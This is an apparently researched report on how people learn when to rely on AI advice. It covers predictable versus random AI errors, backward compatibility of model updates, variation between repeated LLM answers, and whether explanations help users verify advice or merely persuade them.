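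To match it, the unpredictable AI would need an accuracy p at which 4p − 16(1 − p) = 3.2, which gives p = 0.96. More generally, if the predictable AI is right with probability q, the unpredictable one needs

p = 0.8 + 0.2q.

A user who sees an error coming misses a gain of 4 cents, while one who is taken by surprise also loses 16 cents. An AI that fails at random can therefore make only a fifth as many errors as one that fails predictably if it is to be worth as much to the user. At these stakes, an AI that is right half the time and fails predictably is worth as much as one that is right 90 per cent of the time and fails at random.

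The predictable AI's advantage depends on the penalty for wrong advice. If wrong advice cost 4 cents instead of 16, the 90 per cent AI would earn the same 3.2 cents as the predictable AI, and with any smaller penalty it would earn more. The advantage also depends on users having a way to handle the cases where the predictable AI fails. In the game, the "compute" button always gives the right answer. If users had to rely on their own judgement and were right in fewer than half of those cases, they would lose more than 6 cents per case on average, even before counting their effort, which would eliminate the predictable AI's advantage.

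The calculation also assumes that the user already knows the rule, and learning it costs money. A user who accepts five pieces of wrong advice before finding the rule loses 80 cents in penalties. With an advantage of 1.2 cents per case, it takes about 67 cases to recover that. Predictability is therefore worth more to someone who uses a system every day than to someone who uses it a few times a year. Users can also misapply a rule they know. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), some people did so even with the rules on the screen.

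Knowing an AI's weakness can also help in ways the payoffs don't count, because people can sometimes avoid the situations that trigger it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers rigged AIs in a combat game to fail in particular circumstances. One AI failed when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood such a rule were better at choosing when to use the AI, and could also position their units to draw enemies out of the area that triggered the failure. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better partner than a more capable but complex one.

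Bansal and colleagues similarly recommend that developers choosing between two about equally accurate models pick the one whose errors follow a more reliable rule. If the more predictable model is slightly less accurate, developers should weigh that loss against the mistakes users would make by trusting the other model at the wrong time. A simpler rule may be less reliable because it describes the errors less exactly. A tool that recorded past errors for the user might make a more complicated rule manageable.

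### Patterns that users miss

Users of a real system may not notice a pattern in its errors. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) reports on people who used an AI assistant to judge whether blood vessels in videos were flowing or stalled. One version's errors were balanced between the two types of vessel, while two other versions recognised one type better than the other. Afterwards, 72 per cent of users disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what types of error the assistant made. Of the 33 users with an unbalanced version, 21 thought it made equal numbers of errors on both types, and only 9 correctly identified the type it got wrong more often.

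In the terms of the Marvin experiments, this rule was very short but stochastic on both sides, which was also the hardest combination in the game. The rule also depended on whether the vessel was actually stalled, which was what users were trying to find out. Users can act on a pattern only if they can recognise it before they decide, so they would have had to turn this one into a rule about the assistant's verdicts, such as "be more careful when it says a vessel is stalled".

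### Training an AI for teamwork

The Marvin experiments treat the AI's errors as fixed, but developers can also try to change which cases the AI gets wrong. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal and colleagues consider a user who accepts confident advice and decides uncertain cases alone. The AI's accuracy then matters only when the user accepts its advice, but standard training is designed to improve its predictions in every case, including those the user will decide alone.

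A small example shows why this matters. Take the never-wrong user from earlier, whose threshold was 75 per cent because effort cost half the reward and a mistake cost as much as the reward. Deciding alone is then worth 0.5. Assume that both of the following AIs have calibrated confidence:

- The first is 74 per cent confident in each of ten cases. The user solves all ten alone and earns 5.0.
- The second is 95 per cent confident in five cases and 50 per cent confident in the other five. The user accepts the first five, earning 0.9 on each, and solves the rest. The total is 7.0.

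The second AI is slightly less accurate overall (72.5 per cent against 74), but it is much more useful because the user knows which half of its advice to accept.

Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected score instead of the usual measure of predictive performance. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. On the hospital data, one classifier's accuracy fell from 88.1 to 87.7 per cent, while the team's expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760.

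The improvement did not carry over to actual decisions. The expected score gives credit for each accepted recommendation according to the probability the AI assigned to the right answer. When the researchers instead counted right and wrong decisions, the team's score on the hospital data fell from 0.800 to 0.765. It also fell on the other three real datasets, with both types of classifier they tried. The retrained classifiers made more high-confidence predictions, so some of the improvement in the expected score may have come from greater confidence rather than better advice.

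A search through simplified versions of the datasets found classifiers that improved actual decisions, but on the real data the gains on new cases were at most 0.007. The study used simulated users who always followed the break-even rule, not human participants. The ten-case example shows that the most accurate AI need not be the best teammate, but these experiments do not show that developers can build a better teammate for real tasks by training it this way.

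In some cases, a person may do better without an AI teammate. On one of the credit datasets, a classifier with 73 per cent accuracy gave the team an expected score of 0.487, slightly below the 0.5 that the simulated person would earn alone. After retraining, the classifier had low confidence in every case, which left all the decisions to the person.

### Does this apply to generative AI?

Marvin's objects had a few visible features, and its errors followed a rule about those features. A question to a language model has no fixed list of features, and two questions that look alike to the user may get answers of very different quality. In the survey reported in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants who saw a model answer one question correctly became more confident that it would get another right. In one example, Llama-2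 correctly tracked which positions the players in a football team had swapped, then failed on a question with almost the same wording. Errors like these look random to a user even if the model always gives the same answer to the same question.

The survey collected almost 19,000 examples of such inferences. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. A statistical model of the responses predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after seeing a wrong answer (46 per cent) than a right one (32 per cent).

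These inferences can make a more capable AI less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic, but assumes that the second can handle all mathematics. Suppose there are ten questions on each of these three subjects and the Marvin payoffs apply. The user of the first model accepts ten right answers and earns 40 cents, while the user of the second accepts 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones and loses 80 cents.

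The evidence for this effect in actual models is weaker. Vafa and colleagues compared eight language models by how well their performance matched people's predicted expectations. GPT-4 matched best when users were assumed to rely on a model only if they thought it more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and also when that threshold was 90 per cent. At 99 per cent it came last, but the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The comparison used estimates of what people would believe after seeing a single answer, not decisions they made after using a model for some time. All eight models are several generations old, so newer ones may give different results.

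Longer experience with an AI doesn't necessarily teach people where it makes errors. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people's beliefs about an AI's particular strengths and weaknesses remained incomplete. They expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after they had seen evidence to the contrary.

### Errors on easy tasks

Some generative AI systems fail on tasks that people find easy while succeeding on harder ones, a pattern researchers call a *jagged frontier*. This could affect reliance by making the system harder to predict or by making people think less of it. Lab experiments in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) support the second possibility. People treated a failure on an easy task as strong evidence that the AI was bad in general, which could lead them to choose poorly whether to use it.

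Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether such errors also reduce use. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the descriptions themselves and receiving 50 cents for each success. The computer picked a random price each time, and participants bought the chance at that price if their bid was at least as high, so it was best to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them.

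The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and who cared only about their average earnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Actual bids fell by 6 cents between one error and five, while the success rates implied a fall of 20. Participants may have doubted their own ability to write good descriptions or disliked the risk of losing money. The result also fits the finding by Biswas and colleagues that people change their beliefs too little in response to evidence.

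Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy tasks and errors on hard tasks. They averaged 23 cents after easy-task errors and 25 cents after hard-task errors, with an estimated difference of about 1 cent after rounding. The data are also compatible with a gap of about 3 cents, roughly the effect of two additional errors. Easy-task errors lowered participants' stated expectations of AI more than hard-task errors did, so attitudes and behaviour again gave different results. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy-task errors than after five hard-task errors, but more frequent readers and viewers did not.

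To explain the result, Anthis and colleagues distinguish between *alignment* with the user's expectations and *clarity*. A system is aligned if it succeeds and fails where the user would expect, and clear if the user can be confident about what it can and cannot do. Alignment helps people reach clarity with fewer examples, but they can also reach it through experience or because the pattern is easy to notice. A calculator can multiply enormous numbers but can't hold a conversation, and people rely on it easily because they know its limits. In the diagram experiment, "fails on simple diagrams" was about as easy to notice as "fails on complex diagrams", which may be why people bid similar amounts.

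This distinction also applies to the Marvin game, where Marvin's rules were arbitrary, so prior expectations helped little and the results depended on how clear the pattern was. The diagram experiment varied alignment and kept clarity roughly constant. If clarity matters more than alignment, an AI with unusual but regular failures could still be easy to work with.

The diagram experiment can't confirm this, because its main measure was the average bid over eight new tasks. People who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for those than for complex ones, and people who had learned the opposite pattern should have done the reverse. Both groups could have the same average bid as people who had noticed no pattern. Asking people to predict which tasks the tool will get right would measure what they learned more directly. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting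 it Right* (2025) proposes a similar test of whether users have learned a language model's failures.

Direct comparisons between error patterns are still uncommon, as *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, also notes. Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary how surprising the errors are and how easy they are to notice. In some conditions, the tool would fail on easy or hard diagrams, as before. In others, its errors would occur at random or depend on something less obvious, such as unusual characters in the labels. They expect errors with no visible pattern to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks.

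## What happens to learned reliance when the system's behaviour changes?

A user's knowledge of an AI's errors stays useful only while the AI keeps making the same errors. Developers may replace the AI with a version that fails on different cases, and many systems can give different answers to the same question even without an update.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* gives an example of how a more accurate AI can do harm. A doctor uses an AI that predicts with 95 per cent accuracy whether a patient will return to hospital, and she uses its advice to decide who should join a costly support programme. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes new errors on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she may follow wrong advice on the patients for whom she has stopped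 checking it.

### Backward compatibility

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if it still supports older software. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, applied the idea to what users have learned from experience. An update is *locally compatible* with one person's mental model if the new version is right wherever that person trusted the AI and the old version was right. It is *globally compatible* if the new version is right on every case the old one got right, whatever any user believes. Few updates meet that standard, so the researchers use a score:

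compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right.

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. An update that introduces some new errors but fixes more old ones scores below 1, even though it raises accuracy.

The researchers used the Marvin game again to test whether compatibility matters to users. Workers labelled 150 objects, gaining 4 cents when they accepted right advice and losing 16 when they accepted wrong advice. At first Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time and failed on objects with a particular pair of features, such as "blue and square". Halfway through, its accuracy rose to 85 per cent. For one group, the errors still followed the old rule. For the other two groups, the rule gained a third feature. One of these groups got a compatible update, which narrowed the rule, for example to "small, blue and square", so every remaining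 error was of a kind the workers already knew. The other got an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on some objects it had previously got right.

Compatible updates improved the team's score. After the incompatible update, workers scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate version of the AI, Marvin, because they had to learn a new rule for when to rely on it.

The payoffs made that outcome likely. Someone who knew exactly when Marvin failed would earn 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 after it, so the update could add at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting wrong advice once cost 16 cents. A larger improvement or a longer game would have given workers a better chance of gaining from the update.

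### What relearning can recover

Suppose an old model is right on 80 of every 100 cases, and the user knows which 20 it gets wrong and presses "compute" on those. A new model is right on 90, but wrong on 5 of the 80 that the old model got right, so its compatibility score is 75/80, or about 0.94. The table shows what the user earns under the Marvin payoffs.

| User's behaviour | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Average per case |
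|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, errors known | 80 | 0 | 3.2 cents |
| New model, old habits | 75 | 5 | 2.2 cents |
| New model, accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 2.0 cents |
| New model, avoids the new errors only | 75 | 0 | 3.0 cents |
| New model, errors fully relearned | 90 | 0 | 3.6 cents |

A user who keeps the old habits loses almost a third of their earnings, even though the model has improved. The improvement doesn't help them because they still override the model in all 15 cases it fixed. A user who trusts the new model completely does slightly worse.

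A user who fully relearns when to rely on the AI earns 3.6 cents, more than before the update. This requires learning to reject the AI's new errors and to accept its advice on the cases that were fixed. The new errors are much easier to notice, because the user loses money by accepting the wrong advice. A user who has stopped looking at the AI's advice on the fixed cases has no occasion to notice that it is now right. Someone who learns only from losses earns 3.0 cents, still less than before the update.

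Long experience can also slow the first part. Suppose the five new errors all fall on one recognisable type of case, and the user estimates the system's accuracy on that type as the share of right answers seen so far. A user who has seen 50 right answers and no wrong ones must see 13 errors in a row before the estimate falls below the 80 per cent break-even point, which takes 260 cases at five such cases per hundred. A user who has seen only 10 right answers needs 3 errors, or 60 cases. A user who knew that the system had changed could give the old record less weight.

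For the user with old habits, the compatibility score equals the accuracy of the advice they accept. At these payoffs, they would do better to press "compute" every time unless the score exceeds 0.8.

### Training for compatibility

Ordinary retraining can fall well short of that. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and their replacements on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The table gives each classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (guessing gives 0.5).

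| Classifier | Prediction | AUC, old | AUC, new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Death in hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

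Every replacement model was better overall but scored below 0.8 on compatibility. The original model was a weak starting point because it was trained on 200 examples, so updates to a mature system may be less disruptive.

New errors appear because standard training takes no account of the old model. It minimises a loss that grows as the new model gives the right answer a lower probability. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty, which they call *dissonance*:

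total loss = ordinary loss + weight × ordinary loss on cases the old model got right.

If the new model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, the ordinary loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. With a weight of 1, the loss on that case doubles to 1.02 if the old model got it right and stays at 0.51 if the old model got it wrong. Training therefore puts more weight on preserving the old model's successes than on fixing its mistakes. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this pushes the new model towards copying the old mistakes too.

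The penalty lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on how strongly developers apply it. For logistic regression, the curves relating performance to compatibility were fairly flat over their first half, so developers could avoid some new errors without a significant loss in performance. Beyond that, increasing compatibility made the classifier clearly worse. The user study did not test these retrained models, so how much they would help real users is unknown.

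### Updates to language models

Developers often update the leading language models, so users may have little time to relearn when to rely on them. After an update, a model also gets some questions wrong that it used to get right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these changes *negative flips*. Their negative flip rate is 1 minus the compatibility score. In one example, an older version of Qwen correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

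One comparison of successive versions of small open models covered five updates that raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, and after each update the new version failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. That is a flip rate of at least 8 per cent. The models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so the rates may not hold for the largest current systems.

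On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the new errors often fell where the old model was already unsure. The old model's confidence separated these flips from preserved answers with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84. On the programming problems, the AUC was 0.44 to 0.64, close to guessing. The new model's confidence also separated them well on the multiple-choice questions (0.82 to 0.85), but only among questions the old model had got right. Users rarely know which questions those are, and across all the questions the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

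Users may not know that an update has happened. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to chatbots every day for a month. Partway through, Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new version of its chat service, a change visible in the interface mainly as a renamed option. The average score Mistral gave to presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50 and stayed near the new level. For five of the eight quantities measured, the range of daily values after the switch did not overlap with the range before it.

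### How people respond to a new version

When people do know about an update, they have to guess what it changed. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) studied what happens when the explanations change but the advice does not. In the first experiment, 361 people judged whether 30 mushrooms were poisonous. An AI gave its verdict on each mushroom and highlighted the two features that contributed most to it. After 15 mushrooms, participants were told that the AI had been updated. Everyone then saw the verdicts the old model would have given, but the highlighted features stayed the same for some participants and changed partly or almost entirely for others. Two further experiments, with 394 and 412 people, used the same design for predicting loan defaults.

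The changes had no reliable effect on how often participants' final answers matched the AI's. They did affect how participants felt about the AI in the loan experiments, where participants had some idea of which features should matter. When the new explanations replaced features such as the month of the loan with income or credit score, satisfaction rose by about 0.4 standard deviations in the group with the largest change. Satisfaction fell by about the same amount when features such as the month replaced income or credit score. Reported trust moved in the same directions, though less clearly.

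Participants who noticed a bigger change in the explanations tended to think the new version was more accurate, although all the versions gave the same verdicts. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect updates to be improvements and treat the size of the change as a sign of how much better the model has become. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) similarly warns that users may defer to a system because it is the latest version. Announcing an update may therefore raise trust just when users have most reason to check the advice.

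Reliance stayed the same, but participants never learned whether a verdict was right, and the update introduced no new errors for them to find. The experiments therefore tested whether a change in explanations alone alters reliance. They did not test whether explanations could help people notice a change in which cases the system gets wrong.

People can also notice that a system has changed but be wrong about what changed. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users complained that the newer models had lost their warmth. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotionally difficult conversations, each repeated five times, and found no change in measured empathy. It did find a trade-off between the models, which it describes as invisible to users. The complaints may still have had a basis, since a model's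 tone or reply length can affect how warm it seems.

Records of ordinary use suggest that people start experimenting again when they switch models. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 chat sessions from 7,955 users and found that people settled into a few ways of phrasing requests within three to five sessions. When 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again, much like that of new users. These people chose to try the new model, and some of the difference may be ordinary drift, because the study compared their last sessions with GPT-3.5 to their first with GPT-4. The study also looked only at how people phrased requests, so it does not show whether they became more careful with the answers.

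Experimenting with a changed system can improve results. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,893 people to image generators and asked them to reproduce a target picture in at least ten attempts. Those with DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than those with the older DALL-E 2. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, which gave 51 per cent of the improvement. They attribute the other 49 per cent to people adapting their prompts to the better model. Having another AI rewrite people's prompts removed 58 per cent of the gain.

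Each participant used only one model, so nobody had to unlearn habits formed on another, and participants could see at once how close each picture was. Relearning when to trust advice is likely to be harder, because users have old habits to unlearn and may not see at once whether the advice was right. Old prompts still produced better pictures on the new model, whereas in the worked example, keeping old habits of trust left the user worse off than before the update.

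Some model switches require little change to prompts. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reused a prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku with a replacement model, Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved the prompt. Some rewritten prompts reduced errors on the main test by making the model decline more questions, but accuracy fell on a second test. Even when a prompt carries over well, the new model may fail on different questions from the old one.

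### When the same question gets different answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a user who repeats a question may get a different answer. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT sometimes naming Japan and sometimes Hong Kong as the country with the highest life expectancy. Most systems show one answer at a time, which hides this variation. The researchers tested what happens when people can see it.

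Researchers asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three AI-written passages. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany. People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable. Conflict also improved comprehension of the text after the researchers adjusted for factors such as how many passages were correct, but when they analysed the groups separately, the improvement was clear only for people who read two passages. Some participants said the contradiction had made them stop and think.

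Conflict also made people less likely to follow the AI. The table covers people whose first answer differed from the answer in all or most of their passages.

| | All passages agreed | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong, switched to the AI's right answer | 36 of 38 | 27 of 38 |
| First right, switched to the AI's wrong answer | 18 of 19 | 11 of 16 |

When the passages disagreed rather than agreed, relative AI reliance fell from 0.95 to 0.71 and relative self-reliance rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Their sum barely changed, from 1.00 to 1.02. Disagreement therefore made people more reluctant to follow the AI, with almost no sign that they became better at telling when it was wrong. The groups were small and everyone answered the same question, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

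Tsuchiya and Baba found that panels of three AIs led to more accurate decisions than a single AI, but panels of five did not improve accuracy further, and wide disagreement among the AIs confused people. The panels combined different models, whose errors may overlap less than those in one model's repeated answers.

These results support treating visible disagreement as a useful warning. But variation also makes errors harder to predict (more "stochastic", in the terms of the Marvin experiments), because a system that answers a question correctly today may get it wrong tomorrow. Which effect is stronger depends on what the user sees, as a calculation with the Marvin payoffs illustrates.

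Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70 per cent of the time. If it is always right on some questions and always wrong on the rest, a user who knows which are which earns 2.8 cents per case. If it instead has a 70 per cent chance of being right on every question, the user has no pattern to learn. A user who sees one answer then does best by pressing "compute" every time, which earns nothing.

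Showing three independent answers recovers part of the loss. All three are right 34.3 per cent of the time and all three are wrong 2.7 per cent of the time, so a unanimous answer is right about 93 per cent of the time. A user who accepts only unanimous answers earns 0.94 cents per case on average, before counting the time spent reading all three. A two-to-one majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single answer, because the answer that differs cancels out one of the two that agree.

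Disagreement between repeated answers warns the user of errors only if the errors vary from one attempt to the next. An AI that is always wrong on certain questions will give the same wrong answer all three times. A user who doesn't know which questions those are and treats agreement as proof will accept every answer and lose 2 cents per case. In the study by Lee and colleagues, all but one of the people who first had the right answer abandoned it when every passage they saw was wrong.

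## Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

An explanation can change a person's decision by helping them check the advice (*verification*) or by making the advice sound better (*persuasion*). Suppose the navigation app recommends the stadium route and adds, "No events today." A driver who has just passed a crowd in football scarves knows that this is false and takes the other road. If the app instead adds, "Based on live data from 40,000 drivers," the recommendation sounds better every day, including match days, and the driver has nothing to check.

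Explanations help people tell right advice from wrong only when they help people verify the advice. Explanations that just persuade make people accept more of both kinds, as the persuasive interface did in the earlier example. A simple measure of how well a person tells them apart is the share of right advice they accept minus the share of wrong advice they accept. An explanation that exposes errors increases this difference, while one that raises both shares equally leaves it unchanged.

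In an early study, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested explanations with an AI about as accurate as its users, so that people could not do well simply by accepting every answer. According to a summary by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), explanations did not make people more accurate than the AI's answer alone did, but made them more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations.

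### How an explanation persuades

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured the effect of explanations on 257 medical students. Each student read 15 cases and, for each one, divided 100 percentage points among five possible medicines. The student then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, which was right about 73 per cent of the time, and could redistribute the points. Half of the students also saw the model's medical reasoning. The table shows the average probability that students gave to the right medicine after seeing the advice.

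| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Explanations did the most harm when a student's first choice was right and the AI's was wrong, lowering the final probability the student gave the right medicine from 35.7 to 21.3 per cent. When the student was wrong and the AI was right, explanations raised that probability from 74.6 to 88.4 per cent.

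Khanna and colleagues explain this with a *persuasiveness weight*. They start from a student who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. For that student,

odds after advice = odds before advice × 4 × accuracy / (1 − accuracy).

The 4 appears because a wrong recommendation could have been any of the four other medicines. Suppose a student initially gives the recommended medicine a 30 per cent chance, or odds of 0.43. If the AI is right 73 per cent of the time, its recommendation raises the odds to 4.6, or a probability of 82 per cent.

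An explanation multiplies these odds by a further factor:

persuasiveness weight = exp(susceptibility × perceived quality of the explanation).

Perceived quality runs from 0 to 1, and someone with zero susceptibility has a weight of 1, which changes nothing. A weight of 2 would take the student in the example from 82 to 90 per cent, so the student would be treating the AI as if it were right 84 per cent of the time. The weight does not depend on whether the advice is right. Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model produces equally fluent reasoning for right and wrong answers, so both kinds of advice gain the same extra influence on average.

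The model fits the general pattern, but the researchers assume, without measuring it, that right and wrong explanations are equally convincing. Explanations also account for less of the excess trust than the paper's summary suggests. Students who saw explanations changed their beliefs as if the AI were 88.2 per cent accurate when it was right and 79.2 per cent when it was wrong. For students without explanations, these figures were already 83.9 and 75.8 per cent, so explanations added only about 4 and 3 percentage points.

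Some students saw the AI's top two choices with percentages instead of a single recommendation. For them, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when the AI was wrong, compared with 3.1 points for students who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that the percentages made the harm worse. However, among students who saw an explanation, those shown percentages still gave the right medicine a higher probability (11.6 per cent) than those shown a single recommendation (7.3 per cent). The explanation removed much of the caution that the percentages had encouraged.

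### When the gains outweigh the losses

The overall effect of a persuasive explanation depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose an explanation raises a user's accuracy by 5 points when the advice is right and lowers it by 5 points when the advice is wrong. If the AI is right 73 per cent of the time, the average effect is

0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5 = 2.3 points.

If the AI is right 50 per cent of the time, it is

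0.50 × 5 − 0.50 × 5 = 0.

The explanation affects the user in the same way in both cases, but the second AI gives more wrong advice. With any gain and loss, explanations raise average accuracy only if the AI's own accuracy is above

loss / (gain + loss).

For the medical students, this break-even point is 4.9 / 11.2, or 44 per cent. Explanations helped them by 3.3 points on average when the AI was 73 per cent accurate, and would help by only 0.7 points if it were 50 per cent accurate. The second figure assumes that people would respond the same way to a worse AI, although they might trust it less once they had seen it fail.

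Other groups may need a more accurate AI before explanations help them overall. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked laypeople and primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from images. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, a language model's explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, explanations improve laypeople's overall accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 62 per cent of the time. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy among 111 novice medical students, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over having no explanation.

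The physicians in the skin study held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice, which suggests that expertise protects people. But in the study by Khanna and colleagues, explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to students whose first answers were relatively good but unsure. Their performance fell from 22.4 to 10.0 per cent. They gained only 3.6 points when the AI was right, so explanations left them slightly worse off overall. This was an exploratory analysis of students, and practising physicians may know enough to keep a right answer.

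Khanna and colleagues recommend showing explanations only to less competent users. They estimate that this would raise accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 points for showing explanations to everyone. But their estimate applies the 4.7-point gain to all users, even though only half would receive explanations. Averaged over all users, the gain is about 2.35 points, less than the gain from showing explanations to everyone.

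### Higher accuracy without better discrimination

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. They saw photographs, specifications and GPT-5.1's verdict, and some also saw a written explanation. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 75 per cent of them.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
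| Accepted right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice | 9.9 points | 12.3 points |

Explanations clearly made people more likely to accept right advice. The change in how often they overrode wrong advice was small enough to be due to chance. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice widened slightly, but there was no reliable evidence that explanations affected responses to the two differently. Each participant saw wrong advice only four times, so explanations could still have moderately increased or decreased overriding.

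Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with explanations, to roughly 65 per cent. A participant who accepted every AI verdict would have scored 75 per cent. People were rejecting a lot of correct advice, so relying more on the AI improved their accuracy even if they became no better at spotting its mistakes. The paper's interpretation is that the explanations described how the system reached its verdict but gave people no new evidence about the car.

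Explanations may also have opposing effects on the same person, persuading them to accept advice while helping them check it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, had 200 people judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than 15,000 dollars. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half of them also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the AI was wrong half the time.

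Participants who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and were more inclined to hold it responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one. Among people with similar levels of trust and similar views about responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches, as would be expected if they were verifying its advice. But the effects of trust and responsibility outweighed this one. Overall, perceived transparency was associated almost equally with harmful and helpful switches (coefficients of 0.173 and 0.174).

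These links come largely from questionnaires completed after the task, so participants who had often followed the AI might have reported trusting it for that reason. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random, and the correlations between seeing an explanation and switching were small enough to be due to chance (0.105 for harmful switches and 0.039 for helpful ones). The experiment therefore supports the idea of two opposing mechanisms but does not show that explanations caused more mistakes.

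### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people often fail to use explanations because checking them is too much work. If an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists the ingredients, checking the list means estimating the calories in each ingredient, which takes about as much effort as judging the whole meal. On this account, people weigh whether to accept the advice, check it, or do the task alone, and an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking the most attractive option.

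The payoffs from the start of the report can illustrate this. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1. The user can always solve the task correctly with effort λ. Suppose that checking the explanation takes effort c and always reveals whether the advice is right, and that the user then solves the task alone if the advice is wrong. If the advice is right with probability p, checking is worth

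1 − (1 − p)λ − c.

The table is for mazes where the user must find the correct exit. The AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and the values for effort are invented.

| Maze and explanation | Effort to solve | Effort to check | Value of accepting | Value of solving | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, none | 0.10 | – | 0.60 | **0.90** | – |
| Easy, highlighted path | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.90 | **0.93** |
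| Hard, none | 0.50 | – | **0.60** | 0.50 | – |
| Hard, written directions | 0.50 | 0.45 | **0.60** | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Hard, highlighted path | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.80** |

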